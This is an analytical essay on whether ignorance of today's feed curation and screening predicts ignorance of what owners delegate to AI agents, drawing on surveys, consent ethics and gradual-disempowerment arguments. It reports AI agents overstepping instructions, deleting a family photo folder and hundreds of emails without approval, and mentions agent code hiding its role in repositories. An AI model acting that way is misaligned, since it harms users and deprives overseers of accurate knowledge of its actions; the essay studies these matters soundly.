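# Does ignorance of today's algorithmic decisions predict ignorance of what people will delegate to AI?

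## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies and public bodies use software to make many decisions about people. Social media companies use it to choose and order the posts a person sees, which is called algorithmic curation. Employers and lenders use it to sort or reject applicants, which is called algorithmic screening. Developers have recently begun to sell AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending messages, buying goods or editing files, whereas earlier chat assistants only answered questions. Many people do not know about the curation and screening, and some observers infer that people will also not know how much they delegate to AI agents. Delegating here means handing over a task along with the choices involved in doing it.

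The inference has to connect two rather different situations, and there is a well-documented case of the older one. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, showed 40 Facebook users everything their friends had posted over a week or less, beside the posts that had appeared in their own feeds. One participant found a friend whose posts she had never seen. She had taken the silence to mean that they were not close, but Facebook's software had probably filtered the posts out. Months later she told the researchers that she had stopped using the site because "I felt like I was being lied to".

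Now suppose a user connects an AI agent to her email and calendar. It books her dentist, replies to a colleague, turns down an invitation and deletes what looks like junk. Such agents are now familiar enough that *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026), an article on the technology site Engadget, warned ordinary readers against letting Anthropic's assistant send emails without their approval. Like the Facebook user, the agent's user may be missing messages she would have wanted to see, but she asked for the help and the Facebook user did not.

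The argument that joins the two cases has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are largely unaware of the algorithmic decisions that software already makes for them or about them.
2. The causes of this unawareness will also hold for capable AI.
3. So the people and organisations that use capable AI will not know how much they have handed over to it.

Premise 1 is about the present, so surveys and interviews can test it (25 of the 40 Facebook users did not know that their feeds left anything out). The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Ignorance of one technology predicts ignorance of another only if both have the same causes, and at least one possible cause, not being told that the technology is there, does not apply to someone who sets up an agent herself.

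### Principals and decision subjects

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. A decision subject is someone a system makes a decision about, without that person having asked it to. When an employer's software rejects a job applicant, the employer is the principal and the applicant is the decision subject. Patients can also be decision subjects. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on AI diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes that health services tell patients in plain language when a computer system rather than a clinician has analysed their data. The requirement would cover even patients who already suspect this, because guessing correctly is not a substitute for a guarantee of being told.

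The Facebook user is a less clear case. She opened the app, but Facebook designed the filter and set its aims, and she could hardly have asked for a filter she did not know existed. For this question, she is more like the job applicant than the owner of an agent.

The same agent can have both a principal and decision subjects. If it turns down a meeting, its owner is the principal, and the colleague who receives the refusal is a decision subject who never agreed to deal with a machine. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent should govern such effects on bystanders, which is a fair but separate question. The argument's conclusion is about principals, but much of the evidence for premise 1 is about people who were never principals. This is the main reason for caution about inferring the conclusion from premise 1. A principal chooses the system, grants it access to her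 accounts and can usually withdraw that access, while a rejected applicant can do none of this and may have no record to look at if she wants one.

### Existence, occasion and extent

"Unaware" can mean at least three things, and the argument sounds stronger than it is when they run together.

Awareness of existence means knowing that a system makes decisions at all. Most of the Facebook users lacked it. They believed that their feed showed every post by their friends, and that they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or logged in too rarely.

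Awareness of occasion means knowing when the system has made a decision. A participant in the study by Eslami and colleagues noticed that a friend had gone quiet and, knowing of trouble in the friend's family, concluded that the friend had closed her account. The friend had been posting all along, but the feed had hidden her posts. Even a user who knows that feeds are filtered could make this mistake, because the reader sees nothing whether a post was hidden or never written.

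Awareness of extent is knowing how much the system decides in total. When the researchers put the two columns on the screen, 15 of the previously unaware participants were very surprised at how much longer the column of all posts was than the column of posts shown to them. Another participant had worked out without help that a filter existed, because only about 30 of some 900 friends ever seemed to appear. This participant had a rough sense of extent, and a good one for somebody with no access to the data, but could not say exactly what was going on.

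The argument's conclusion is about extent, meaning how much a system decides. Someone who does not know that a system exists cannot know its extent, but knowing that it exists is not enough. The owner of an email agent knows that it exists and may see a particular reply in her sent folder, but she may have little idea how many messages it answered last month or what kinds of choices it made in answering them. She would not learn much from a count alone, since four hundred deleted newsletters may matter less than one declined job interview.

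Extent can also grow without any new decision by the principal. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes how one broad instruction may set off a chain of smaller actions involving several online services and other AI agents. Unless someone has defined the scope of the original consent, it can extend to parties the user never meant to share anything with. A person who types "Sort out my trip to Lisbon" may see it as a single act of delegation, but it may involve dozens of decisions about price, timing, personal data and whom to contact.

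Evidence that people did not know about feed filters bears on the conclusion only indirectly. It shows that people did not know an algorithm was making decisions at all, and the owner of an AI agent is better informed about that than feed users were. The conclusion depends on owners not knowing how much their agents decide, and they may be no better informed than feed users about that.

### Why the principal's knowledge matters

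What owners know about how much they delegate to AI becomes a central concern in the more hopeful case, where AI systems are intent aligned. If the systems worked against their owners, that knowledge would be a secondary worry. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants it to do. Such a system can still misread an instruction or guess wrongly about a preference, but it has no competing goal of its own.

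Even if developers achieve this, the principal still has to decide how much of her correspondence, money or business to run through an agent, and the agent's goodwill can't decide that for her. She decides by consenting, and by withdrawing consent when the arrangement has gone further than she likes. Her consent is then the remaining safeguard, at least against losses from handing over too much to a system that serves her faithfully.

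The thesis of gradual disempowerment applies this worry to whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that small improvements in AI could cost humans their influence over the future, without a sudden takeover or AI systems coordinating to seize power. On their account, institutions have served human interests because they needed human participation, and that need weakens as machines become the more competitive choice for labour, decision-making and even companionship. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay on the same thesis, stresses that people would grant this power voluntarily, a little more each time, even if AI were aligned with its users. If so, people could in principle stop, but a person who does not know what power she has already granted is badly placed to judge whether to grant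 more.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, argues that the most convincing versions of the thesis depend on either misaligned AI or a small group of humans ending up with the power. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe of either kind. Two of the objections bear directly on consent. One is that truthful, highly capable assistants would warn people who were heading for disaster. The other is that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

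If the objection from truthful assistants held, it would also remove the ignorance, because the agent would tell its principal how much it was doing. That requires more than intent alignment as Christiano defines it. A principal may want an empty inbox and an undisturbed afternoon, and an agent that tries to give her what she wants has a reason to keep quiet about the details. It would volunteer how much it was doing only if she wanted to know, or if its developers had separately required disclosure. The notes include a similar concession in their attempt at the best case for the thesis, in which most people come to prefer AI systems that play down the risks.

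Handing decisions to AI can turn out well for someone who never agreed to it. The objection that handing over may be good is therefore partly right, but it does not address consent. *Contentment is not consent*, a legal article on the confinement of disabled people, draws this distinction in a much graver setting. It reports the philosopher Dougherty's principle that consent is valid only if the person is in a good enough position to decide, which requires having understood the risks, benefits and alternatives. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues more generally that for consent to be valid, a person must understand what she is authorising, as well as being competent and choosing freely.

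Medical ethicists have debated for decades how much a person must understand for her consent to be valid. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, start from studies in which participants in clinical research often poorly understood the risks or the fact that a treatment was experimental. On the standard view, valid consent requires understanding everything the researcher has a duty to disclose, so many of these participants never validly consented. Bromwich and Millum (2013) reject this view, holding that consent can be valid even if the person has not understood everything the other party should have disclosed. By analogy, an agent's owner can validly consent without being able to list its actions in advance, but she must understand what kind of authority she has given it and roughly how far that authority extends. This is a modest form of awareness of extent.

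### Ignorance that does no harm

People delegate so that they can remain ignorant of some details. An investor pays a fund manager so that she does not have to follow each trade, and a patient does not check her doctor's pharmacology. Neither loses control merely by not knowing these details, because the investor receives statements and can withdraw her money, and the patient can ask questions, seek a second opinion or stop the treatment. Patients gained this control without having to become doctors. Medicine once relied on trust alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how, over the 20th century, a doctrine that put patients in charge of their own care displaced the assumption that the doctor knows best.

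Ignorance of details is harmless as long as the principal can find out what happened and reverse it. Users of AI agents seem to want both abilities. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined interviews with a follow-up survey, software practitioners cared whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what it had done. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave a general-purpose agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work, but wanted it to ask before any step that was irreversible or visible to outsiders. They minded unauthorised actions more than wrong answers. Both groups probably know more about software than the average buyer of an agent, so their preferences are a better guide to what careful principals want than to what most principals will check.

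Reversal can also depend on how soon the principal finds out. According to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the investor Nick Davidov asked an agent to organise his wife's desktop and approved its request to delete temporary Office files. By his account, the agent then deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. The files were not in the trash and there was no local backup, but he recovered them, or began to, through an Apple service that keeps removed files for 30 days. He knew to look for them because the agent had reported the mistake at once. If he had found out two months later, he would still have known what had happened but could not have undone it.

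Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had told her agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. The agent had done this for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed its working record to save space and lost the instruction, and the agent began to delete and archive hundreds of emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

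Both are cases of overreach, in which an agent acts outside what the user asked for, and they reached the newspapers because the users noticed. A user whose agent stays within its instructions and does the work tolerably well may go for months without a reason to ask how much it decides. We can learn very little about such users from the cases that make headlines.

Over those months, people can also lose the ability to reverse the delegation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They can lose any one of these and keep the others. A firm may have a complete record of what its agents did last year and the formal authority to switch them off, but no longer employ anyone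 who could do their work.

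## What surveys show about present ignorance

Estimates of the share of people unaware of algorithmic decisions range from about a fifth to nearly two thirds. Differences in country, year and platform explain part of this range, but differences in the questions explain much more. Researchers have asked people whether their feed leaves posts out, whether they understand why posts appear, whether they have used "AI" in the past week, and whether they know that lenders use algorithms. Writers then cite the answers to all these questions as measures of the same ignorance.

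### Knowing that software filters the feed

One of the higher estimates, 62.5%, comes from the Facebook study by Eslami and colleagues, in which 25 of the 40 users were unaware that their feed was filtered. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend shared a public story with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. They did not ask whether participants had heard of an algorithm, but they did ask whether participants missed any stories they would have liked to see, and why. The unaware group were sure the friend's story would appear, while the aware group said some kind of filtering might remove it. The researchers opened FeedVis, their tool for comparing posts side by side, only after these questions.

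This method is good for measuring whether people know a filter exists. The Sarah question contains no jargon and doesn't hint at a filter, and bluffing is hard in a long interview. Its weakness is the sample. The researchers roughly matched it to the US population on gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, but they recruited around Champaign, Illinois, and 21 of the 40 participants studied or worked at the University of Illinois. Even with a random sample of 40 Facebook users, the true share who were unaware of the filter could plausibly have been anywhere from 47% to 76%.

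The unaware participants also used Facebook less. They opened it about 7 times a day on average, compared with 27 for the aware participants, although a few people who were on the site almost constantly raise the second average. On those averages, the unaware 62.5% made only about 30% of the group's visits, so people who knew that a filter existed did most of the feed reading. The 62.5% is still the right figure to quote, because the argument is about people rather than visits.

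In the same year, Rader and Gray (2015) seemed to find the opposite. They asked Facebook users in an online survey whether the site showed them everything their friends posted, and most believed it did not. Later sources give different percentages for this group. IntoTheMinds' *Facebook : how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm*, a post on a market-research blog, gives 73%, while *Friend Network as Gatekeeper* (2020), a study of the Chinese messaging app WeChat, gives "over 60%". *Algorithmic Distortion of Informational Landscapes* (Roth, 2019) has the fullest account. It reports that about 500 users answered yes, no or maybe and then wrote a paragraph explaining why, and that about 80% described signs of curation, such as posts that were unexpectedly missing. The figures probably differ because some count the short answers and others count themes in the written ones.

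Whichever figure is right, it does not contradict the 62.5%, because a person can believe that posts go missing without knowing that software removes them. Roth lists four overlapping attitudes. About 25% of users assumed their friends were controlling who saw each post, about 20% had no idea what was going on, and about 45% speculated about how the algorithm worked. (The blog post puts the speculators at 20%, possibly by confusing them with the group who had no idea.) If only the people who speculated about an algorithm count as aware, Rader and Gray's 45% is close to the 37.5% in the smaller study. This measure can slightly undercount awareness, since someone may know about an algorithm without mentioning it in a survey.

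The wording of the questions also widened the gap between the two results. Asking whether Facebook shows you everything suggests that it might not, so a suspicious person will say no without having thought about it before. This probably makes people look more aware than they are. The question about Sarah encourages people to say yes, which may make them look less aware than they are, if some participants who knew vaguely about a filter did not think of it while imagining Sarah.

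Both studies are more than ten years old, and they describe past users better than people who use feeds today. Several newer surveys cover larger populations. In September 2019 a polling company gave 1,065 adults in Germany a list of nine situations and asked them to tick those in which AI technologies are commonly used. *Artificial Intelligence in Online Environments* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) reports that 44% ticked the curation of social media feeds, fewer than ticked the ranking of search results (59%) or advertising on social media (57%). Most people correctly left the list's two decoys blank (Wikipedia articles and the website of a local restaurant), so respondents were not ticking everything.

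Some of the other 56% may still have known that software chooses their posts. The question was about AI, which the survey defined as self-learning programs that analyse personal data, and a person might know that software selects posts without believing that it learns or uses personal data. Half of the respondents also finished the questionnaire of about 40 questions in under six minutes, or roughly eight seconds per question, so some may have left the box unticked because they were rushing.

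An American knowledge test gave higher figures. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that 70.5% of Twitter users and 54% of non-users knew that Facebook's algorithms determine which news stories appear there. How much respondents appeared to know about Google in the same test depended heavily on wording. Only 53.1% correctly answered that an algorithm determines the search results, but 74.1% knew that two people who search for the same phrase may get different results. At least a fifth of respondents therefore knew that results can differ between people but missed the question that contained the term "algorithm".

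*Artificial intelligence and the dawn of an algorithmic divide* (Eder and Sjøvaag, 2024) reports a higher, more recent figure from Sehl and Eder (2023), who found that three quarters of respondents in Germany and the UK had heard of algorithms personalising the news and had noticed it in their own use of websites, apps or social media. Agreeing that one has heard of something is much easier than picking it from a list, so the gap between this figure and the German 44% of 2019 is not good evidence of a steep rise in awareness.

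The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) all seem to have taken it for granted that an algorithm chose their posts, and they guessed at how it did so. One thought it showed whatever she or he had "interacted with most", and another thought search history played a part. A handful of young people can't represent everyone who uses a feed.

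### Understanding why a post appears

In May and June 2018, Pew Research Center asked American adults who use Facebook whether they understood why their news feed included certain posts but not others. *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* reports that 53% said they did not, including 20% who said they did not understand the feed at all well. Only 38% of users aged 50 and over said they had a good understanding, compared with 59% of those under 30.

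Respondents learn from this question that the feed leaves some posts out. Someone who had never heard of the filter would reasonably answer that she did not understand it, but someone who had known about it for years could give the same answer. The 53% is therefore not an estimate of how many people are unaware that the filter exists. It measures something different from the 62.5%, so neither figure confirms the other.

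The 53% may not have been the less informed half. By the time Eslami and colleagues wrote, Facebook was using close to 100,000 factors to choose posts, and nobody outside the company could have explained why one post ranked above another, so "Not very well" was an accurate answer. Pew did not test the people who claimed to understand, and their confidence is weak evidence that they did. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, one of the participants most satisfied with their own feeds said that "I and I alone curate my own feed and content". That person would presumably have told Pew that they understood their feed.

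Another Pew question gives better, though still indirect, evidence of whether people know that an algorithm selects their posts. Just 14% of Facebook users thought that ordinary people had a lot of control over what appears in the feed, and 28% thought that they had none. The latter group presumably suspected that someone or something else controlled it. This fits Rader and Gray's findings, in which respondents mostly sensed that something was selecting posts even when they could not say what.

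### Not calling it AI

Nearly all Americans use products with AI features, but 64% do not realise it, according to Maese in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*. The figures come from a survey of nearly 4,000 American adults that the polling company Gallup ran in late 2024 with Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology, and published in January 2025.

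Gallup first asked people whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days. 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were not sure, so 64% did not report using one. It then asked about six kinds of product that it counted as AI-enabled: virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shopping. 99% had used at least one of them that week and 83% had used four or more. Some press accounts, including Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI*, mistakenly gave 64% as the share who had reported using such products.

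Adding the two groups together stretches the word "unaware", since a person who is not sure whether a product contains AI has made no mistake. The larger problem is that the other 50% were wrong about whether a product contains AI, not necessarily about whether it makes decisions for them. Weather was the most popular item on the list, at 87%. Someone who checks the forecast without thinking of it as AI has missed a fact about how meteorologists and app developers work, but the app only predicts rain, and she still decides whether to take an umbrella. A navigation app does choose a route, but the driver asked it to, can see the route on the screen and can ignore it.

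Streaming services, shopping sites and social media fit the premise better, because their software chooses what to show people who may believe they are seeing everything. Some respondents who said no probably did not know that software was making these choices. But Gallup's first question does not distinguish them from respondents who knew that a shop recommends products and do not call that artificial intelligence.

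The figures for virtual assistants suggest that the second kind of respondent was common. Among those who had answered no to the question about AI, 35% had used an assistant that week, as had 47% of those who were unsure. Given the sizes of the three groups, nearly half of those who had used Siri, Alexa or something similar had not answered yes. They had spoken to a machine and heard it reply, so they almost certainly knew it was there. Maese concludes more modestly that many people do not recognise these assistants as a form of AI, and the data support this. The headline figure measures which products people call AI. It would support the premise only if people who misname a technology also failed to notice what it decides, which the survey did not test.

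### Screening in hiring and credit

Most of these figures are about feeds and apps, but a European survey of 10,960 people by Grzymek and Puntschuh (2019) covered screening. Eder and Sjøvaag report that one fifth of its respondents were unaware that algorithms are used in areas such as lending, job selection and medical diagnosis. That figure covers these uses as a group, so the share unaware of hiring software in particular may have been higher or lower.

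A fifth is surprisingly low. More people seem to have known about scoring and screening than knew about feeds in most of the other surveys, even though a Facebook user sees the feed every day and can notice that a friend has vanished from it, while a person may apply for a loan twice in a decade and never see the software that scores her. Perhaps computers have a reputation for dealing with loans. Naming the area in the question may also have raised the measured awareness, as it did for Rader and Gray. In the same survey, 48% of respondents had little or no familiarity with what an algorithm is, so quite a few of those who accepted that algorithms help to choose job candidates must have had only a hazy idea of what that meant.

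An applicant who knows that some employers use screening software also learns very little from this about her own application. If she receives a rejection at two in the morning, she may guess, perhaps correctly, that no human read her application, but she still doesn't know whether this employer used software or whether the software decided anything in her case.

### When, and how much

There is little evidence on whether people notice when an algorithm makes a decision, and most of it comes from the same 40 Facebook users. When FeedVis showed them the hidden posts, 11 of the 25 unaware participants learned they had been wrong about friends who never appeared in their feeds. Seven had assumed that those friends didn't post. The researchers could find these mistakes only because they had an unfiltered list to compare with the feed. A survey alone can't find them, because respondents can't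 report decisions they didn't notice.

There is even less evidence about whether people know how much is filtered. Before opening FeedVis, Eslami and colleagues asked participants whether posts went missing and why, but not how many. Fifteen participants were very surprised by the length of the full list, which implies that they would have guessed too low. But surprise is a rough measure, and people who have just learned that a filter exists would be surprised by almost any number. Participants could also move friends between three groups based on how often the feed showed their posts, and on average they moved 43% of them. When they sorted individual posts into shown and hidden, they moved only 17%. Both figures compare what the filter did with what participants wanted it to do, not with what they had believed it did.

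The participants who had known about the filter all along offer a better clue. When the researchers wrote to them two to six months later, they said that FeedVis had given them information that Facebook's own pages did not. They had known that the filter existed but not much about its extent, which is the position owners of AI agents will be in if the argument is right. There were only 15 of these participants, and not all answered the follow-up.

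*The Ranking Effect* (2025) examined how people choose posts on r/popular, a feed on the discussion site Reddit, and found that a post's position strongly influenced whether they picked it. Participants rarely mentioned position when they explained their choices. They may have underestimated how much the order affected them, although not mentioning its influence is different from denying it. The effect of a ranking on a reader is also harder to notice than a deleted email.

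The table sorts the figures by what each of them can support.

| Source | What researchers asked or observed | Result | Level of awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eslami and colleagues | Would a friend's public story appear in your feed? | 25 of 40 did not know of the filter | Existence |
| Rader and Gray, in Roth | Does Facebook show you everything, and why do you think so? | About 80% noticed signs of curation; about 45% speculated about an algorithm | Existence |
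| Kozyreva and colleagues | Where is AI commonly used? | 44% ticked social media feeds | Existence, if people call it AI |
| Nieman Lab | Do algorithms determine the news on Facebook? | 70.5% of Twitter users and 54% of others knew | Existence |
| Sehl and Eder, in Eder and Sjøvaag | Have you heard of and noticed personalised news? | Three quarters had | Existence, with a little occasion |
| Grzymek and Puntschuh, in Eder and Sjøvaag | Awareness of algorithms in lending, hiring and similar areas | One fifth were unaware | Existence |
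| Pew Research Center | Do you understand why certain posts appear? | 53% did not | None (reasons for a choice) |
| Maese | Did you use an AI-enabled product this week? | 64% said no or were unsure | None (use of the label "AI") |
| Eslami and colleagues | Reactions to friends whose posts the feed had hidden | 11 of the 25 unaware users had misjudged them | Occasion |
| Eslami and colleagues | Reactions to the full list of posts | 15 of the 25 were very surprised by its length | Extent, indirectly |
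| *The Ranking Effect* | Reasons people gave for choosing posts | They rarely named rank, which had a strong influence | Extent, indirectly |

The conclusion needs evidence on whether people know how much a system decides, but researchers have hardly measured this. Nothing in the table compares people's beliefs about that amount with the truth. A simple test would be to ask a few hundred people what share or number of their friends' posts the feed hid last week, then compare their answers with a list like the one in FeedVis. This would be more useful to the argument than another national survey on whether people have heard of algorithms.

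The first premise, that people are "largely unaware" of algorithmic decisions, is too strong as originally stated. One small American sample was largely unaware that such decisions existed, but that was about a decade ago. In later surveys with usable questions, between a quarter and a half of respondents did not know that software selects their news or posts, and the share depends heavily on the wording. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a paper on medical chatbots that reviews some of the same research, describes people's understanding as uneven and dependent on context rather than as ignorance. This seems right for whether people know that algorithmic decisions exist. People may well be largely unaware of how extensive those decisions are. The little evidence available points that way, but it comes from a few dozen Facebook users and a study of how people pick posts on Reddit.

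## Why people do not know, and which causes carry over to AI agents

The second premise is that whatever keeps people ignorant of algorithmic decisions today will also keep them ignorant of what they delegate to capable AI. Someone could defend this by treating AI agents as the latest in a series of similar technologies and expecting the usual result. They could also work out why people are ignorant now, then check whether the same causes are present when someone hands a task to an agent.

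### Forecasting from past cases

Project planners use reference-class forecasting to predict how a project will turn out from the record of similar projects, ignoring its own details. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) illustrates the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it would need 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken, the team's expert said that about 40% had given up and could not think of any that had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

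The method is to choose a class of similar past cases, find out how their outcomes were distributed, and place the new case in that distribution. Applied to AI agents, the argument would be that software that decides things for people has usually left them ignorant of what it decides, and an agent is such software, so its owner will probably be ignorant too. The method is attractive because the forecaster needs no theory of how owners will behave, so she can't adjust one to get the answer she hopes for.

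To predict what people will know about agents' decisions, we first have to choose a class of things to compare agents with. An agent is software that makes decisions for people, like a feed, but it is also a helper hired to do a job, like an accountant or a travel agent. People who hire accountants know that they have handed over their tax returns. Hajek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* describes the general difficulty: the probability of a claim can depend on how we classify the thing it is about. The method itself gives us no way to decide whether an agent is more like a feed or more like an accountant.

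Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method and concluded that its accuracy depends on choosing the right class. A broad class mixes unlike cases, while a narrow one may contain too few for any statistics. For example, nobody has yet built a fusion power plant, so some forecasters propose estimating the cost from other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

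Finding the distribution is even harder. Kahneman's expert could at least remember how long the other teams had taken, but researchers have hardly measured how much people know about what algorithms decide. So there is no record of past outcomes to compare an AI agent's owner with.

Cantarelli and colleagues also report the criticism that reference-class forecasting uses data about effects and neglects causes. This may be tolerable in construction, where a planner can budget for overruns without knowing what causes them. By Flyvbjerg's figures, bridges and tunnels cost on average about a third more than forecast. But an agent's owner chose it, unlike a feed's user, and whether that difference matters depends on why people are ignorant of feeds.

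### Extrapolating from shared causes

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher of science Daniel Steel examined how researchers carry causal claims from one population to another. His main example is aflatoxin, a toxin that caused cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers cannot ethically feed it to people, so they have to decide which animal is the better guide. That seems to require knowing how aflatoxin acts in humans, but if they knew that, they would not need either animal. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, quotes Steel's summary of the critics' complaint that with such knowledge "extrapolation would be unnecessary".

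The argument about AI agents is circular in the same way. To show that feeds and agents leave people ignorant for the same reasons, we would need to know what the owners of agents fail to notice and why. If we already knew that, we would not need evidence from Facebook to reach the conclusion.

One response is to assume the two cases are alike until someone finds a relevant difference. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least. A person who had never used a feed or an agent would know of no differences between them, and so could infer freely from one to the other.

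Steel proposes breaking the causal process into stages and comparing the two cases only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. For example, the first stage of aflatoxin metabolism is similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second, mice detoxify the substance very effectively, but rats and humans do not. This difference made rats the better model for humans, and researchers could establish it partly from human cells in the laboratory, without exposing anyone to the toxin.

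This method supports only a modest conclusion. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) finds it promising but notes that it shows only that a cause has some effect in the new population, not how the cause works there. *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) adds that predicting the size of an effect takes much stronger assumptions than predicting that there will be one. We might therefore learn from comparing feeds with agents that some ignorance will persist, but not that 62.5% of owners will have it.

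Khosrowi also argues that the circle is a matter of degree. The more evidence a researcher gathers about the new case, the less the old case contributes to the conclusion. Before anyone has measured what owners of AI agents know, we can look at what a product shows its owner. Once there are enough studies of owners, the argument should no longer use the evidence about feeds, and would be better without it.

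### Six causes compared

The best evidence about the causes of present ignorance comes from the Facebook users who knew about the filter. Eslami and colleagues found that 12 of these 15 participants had noticed some friends appearing far more often than others. Seven had reasoned that Facebook had too much material to show all of it, and three had heard about the filter from other people or the news. Most of them had worked it out for themselves, which raises the question of why the other 25 participants had not.

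People do not know about these systems partly because a third party chose them, and a person can live for years with software that someone else installed without learning that it is there. An agent's owner usually knows it is there because she set it up herself, though there will be exceptions, such as when an employer adds an agent to software that its staff already use. The owner may also have chosen less than she thinks, since she can pick a product by its brand without knowing whose model will process her email. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, found that nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

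Users are also not told when a feed hides a post, so a hidden post looks the same to them as one that nobody wrote. Many of an agent's actions do leave traces, such as a sent message, a receipt or a changed file. When an agent asks for permission, its owner learns of the action before it happens, though she loses this notice if she switches to automated approval. But a decision to do nothing leaves no such trace, so if an agent judges that a message is not worth mentioning, its owner may never learn of the message or the judgement. This cause of ignorance is therefore weaker for an agent's owner than for a feed's users. It still applies to the people her agent deals with, because most agents in the Index do not disclose by default that they are AI.

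Users of a feed never see the alternatives that the software rejected, and the Facebook study suggests that this helps keep them unaware of the filtering. Seven participants ran a Facebook page or group, and Facebook gave them figures on how many people each of their posts reached. All seven knew that their own feeds were filtered. They had seen that some posts reached more people than others, suspected a filter, and assumed that it applied to their personal feeds too. If running a page were unrelated to awareness, the chance that all seven would be among the 15 aware participants would be only about 1 in 2,900. (The paper's table of statistical tests gives a stronger result for changing one's feed settings, but the counts in its text imply that the two rows are swapped.) People who run pages may simply be more curious about Facebook, so the figures may not fully explain their awareness.

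This cause also applies to agents. If a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel, she sees the one it chose, but not the sixty it passed over or its decision to rule out everything without parking. She could repeat the search herself, but then she would be doing the job she delegated. Facebook users could likewise have visited their friends' pages one by one, and a few of the aware participants had found missing posts that way. Developers could make agents list what they rejected, which would be useful for hotels, but a list of every email the agent decided to leave alone would be like another inbox to read.

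Design can hide even the steps that a system took. *Investigating Users' Understanding of Invisible Algorithms and Designing around It* (Eslami and Karahalios, 2017) says that algorithms are usually hidden to protect intellectual property and to make systems effortless to use by sparing users the details. The paper states this as background, not as a finding. The wish to save effort should be at least as strong with agents, because people use agents to save effort.

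For example, Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* describes an update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that replaced the names of the files the agent was working on with a line such as "Read 3 files". The stated aim was to simplify the display so that users could concentrate on what mattered, such as the changes to their code. Developers replied that they needed the file names for security checks and to catch mistakes early. Later versions also stopped displaying text about the agent's ongoing reasoning, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), which relays a report by Bloomberg.

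Feedbagel's *Anthropic's Claude Code Update Hides File Access Details, Drawing Developer Criticism* notes that a keyboard shortcut still shows the file names. Nothing comparable existed for the posts that Facebook had hidden, so this cause is weaker for AI agents, at least while AI developers keep the details accessible. However, the programmers who complained had used the earlier display and knew what was missing. Someone who starts with the short version has no reason to miss the file names and may not think to press the key.

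Even when people could find out, they may not think it is worth the effort. Six of the 40 Facebook users had never changed a feed setting, and all six were unaware of the filter. One thought she could do it if she were "willing to invest the kind of time to find out how", but she had not been willing. The same participant later left Facebook because she felt lied to, so the information mattered a great deal to her, but she could not have known that before she had it.

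Longer exposure would not have helped her much. Aware and unaware participants did not differ noticeably in how many years they had used Facebook, how many friends they had or how much of their friends' content the feed showed. They differed in how actively they used the site, for example by posting or adjusting settings. Some of the causation may run the other way, since people who know about a filter have a reason to adjust it. But if active use is what teaches people about a system, this cause carries over to agents, because they take over the activity, and it probably gets stronger as they do more. People who answer their own email learn what is in their inbox by working through it. After they delegate the job, they have to make a separate effort to learn the same things, which reduces the time the agent saves them.

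Secrecy, the last possible cause, may have mattered less for feeds than people suppose. Facebook kept its ranking method secret, but it let users choose between "Top Stories" and "Most Recent", which was a fairly public hint that something was ranking the stories. Secrecy explains why nobody outside the company could say how the filter worked, but it does less to explain why 25 people did not know the filter existed.

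Developers of agents are secretive too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related fields, and only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations specific to agents. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code. Scientific American reported that developers found parts of Claude Code that appear to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration, and code that removes Anthropic's product names from work in public software repositories to hide the agent's part in it. Secrecy about methods therefore carries over to agents. But a company has little commercial reason to hide from an agent's owner which of her emails the agent deleted, so secrecy is more likely to keep her from knowing why the agent acts as it does than how much it does.

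| Cause of ignorance | Feed or screening software | Agent, for the person who assigns the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party chose the system | A platform or employer installed it | The owner chose the product, though perhaps not the model inside it | Reverses |
| Nothing announces the decision | A hidden post looks like a silent friend | Actions often leave traces, but decisions to do nothing do not | Weakens |
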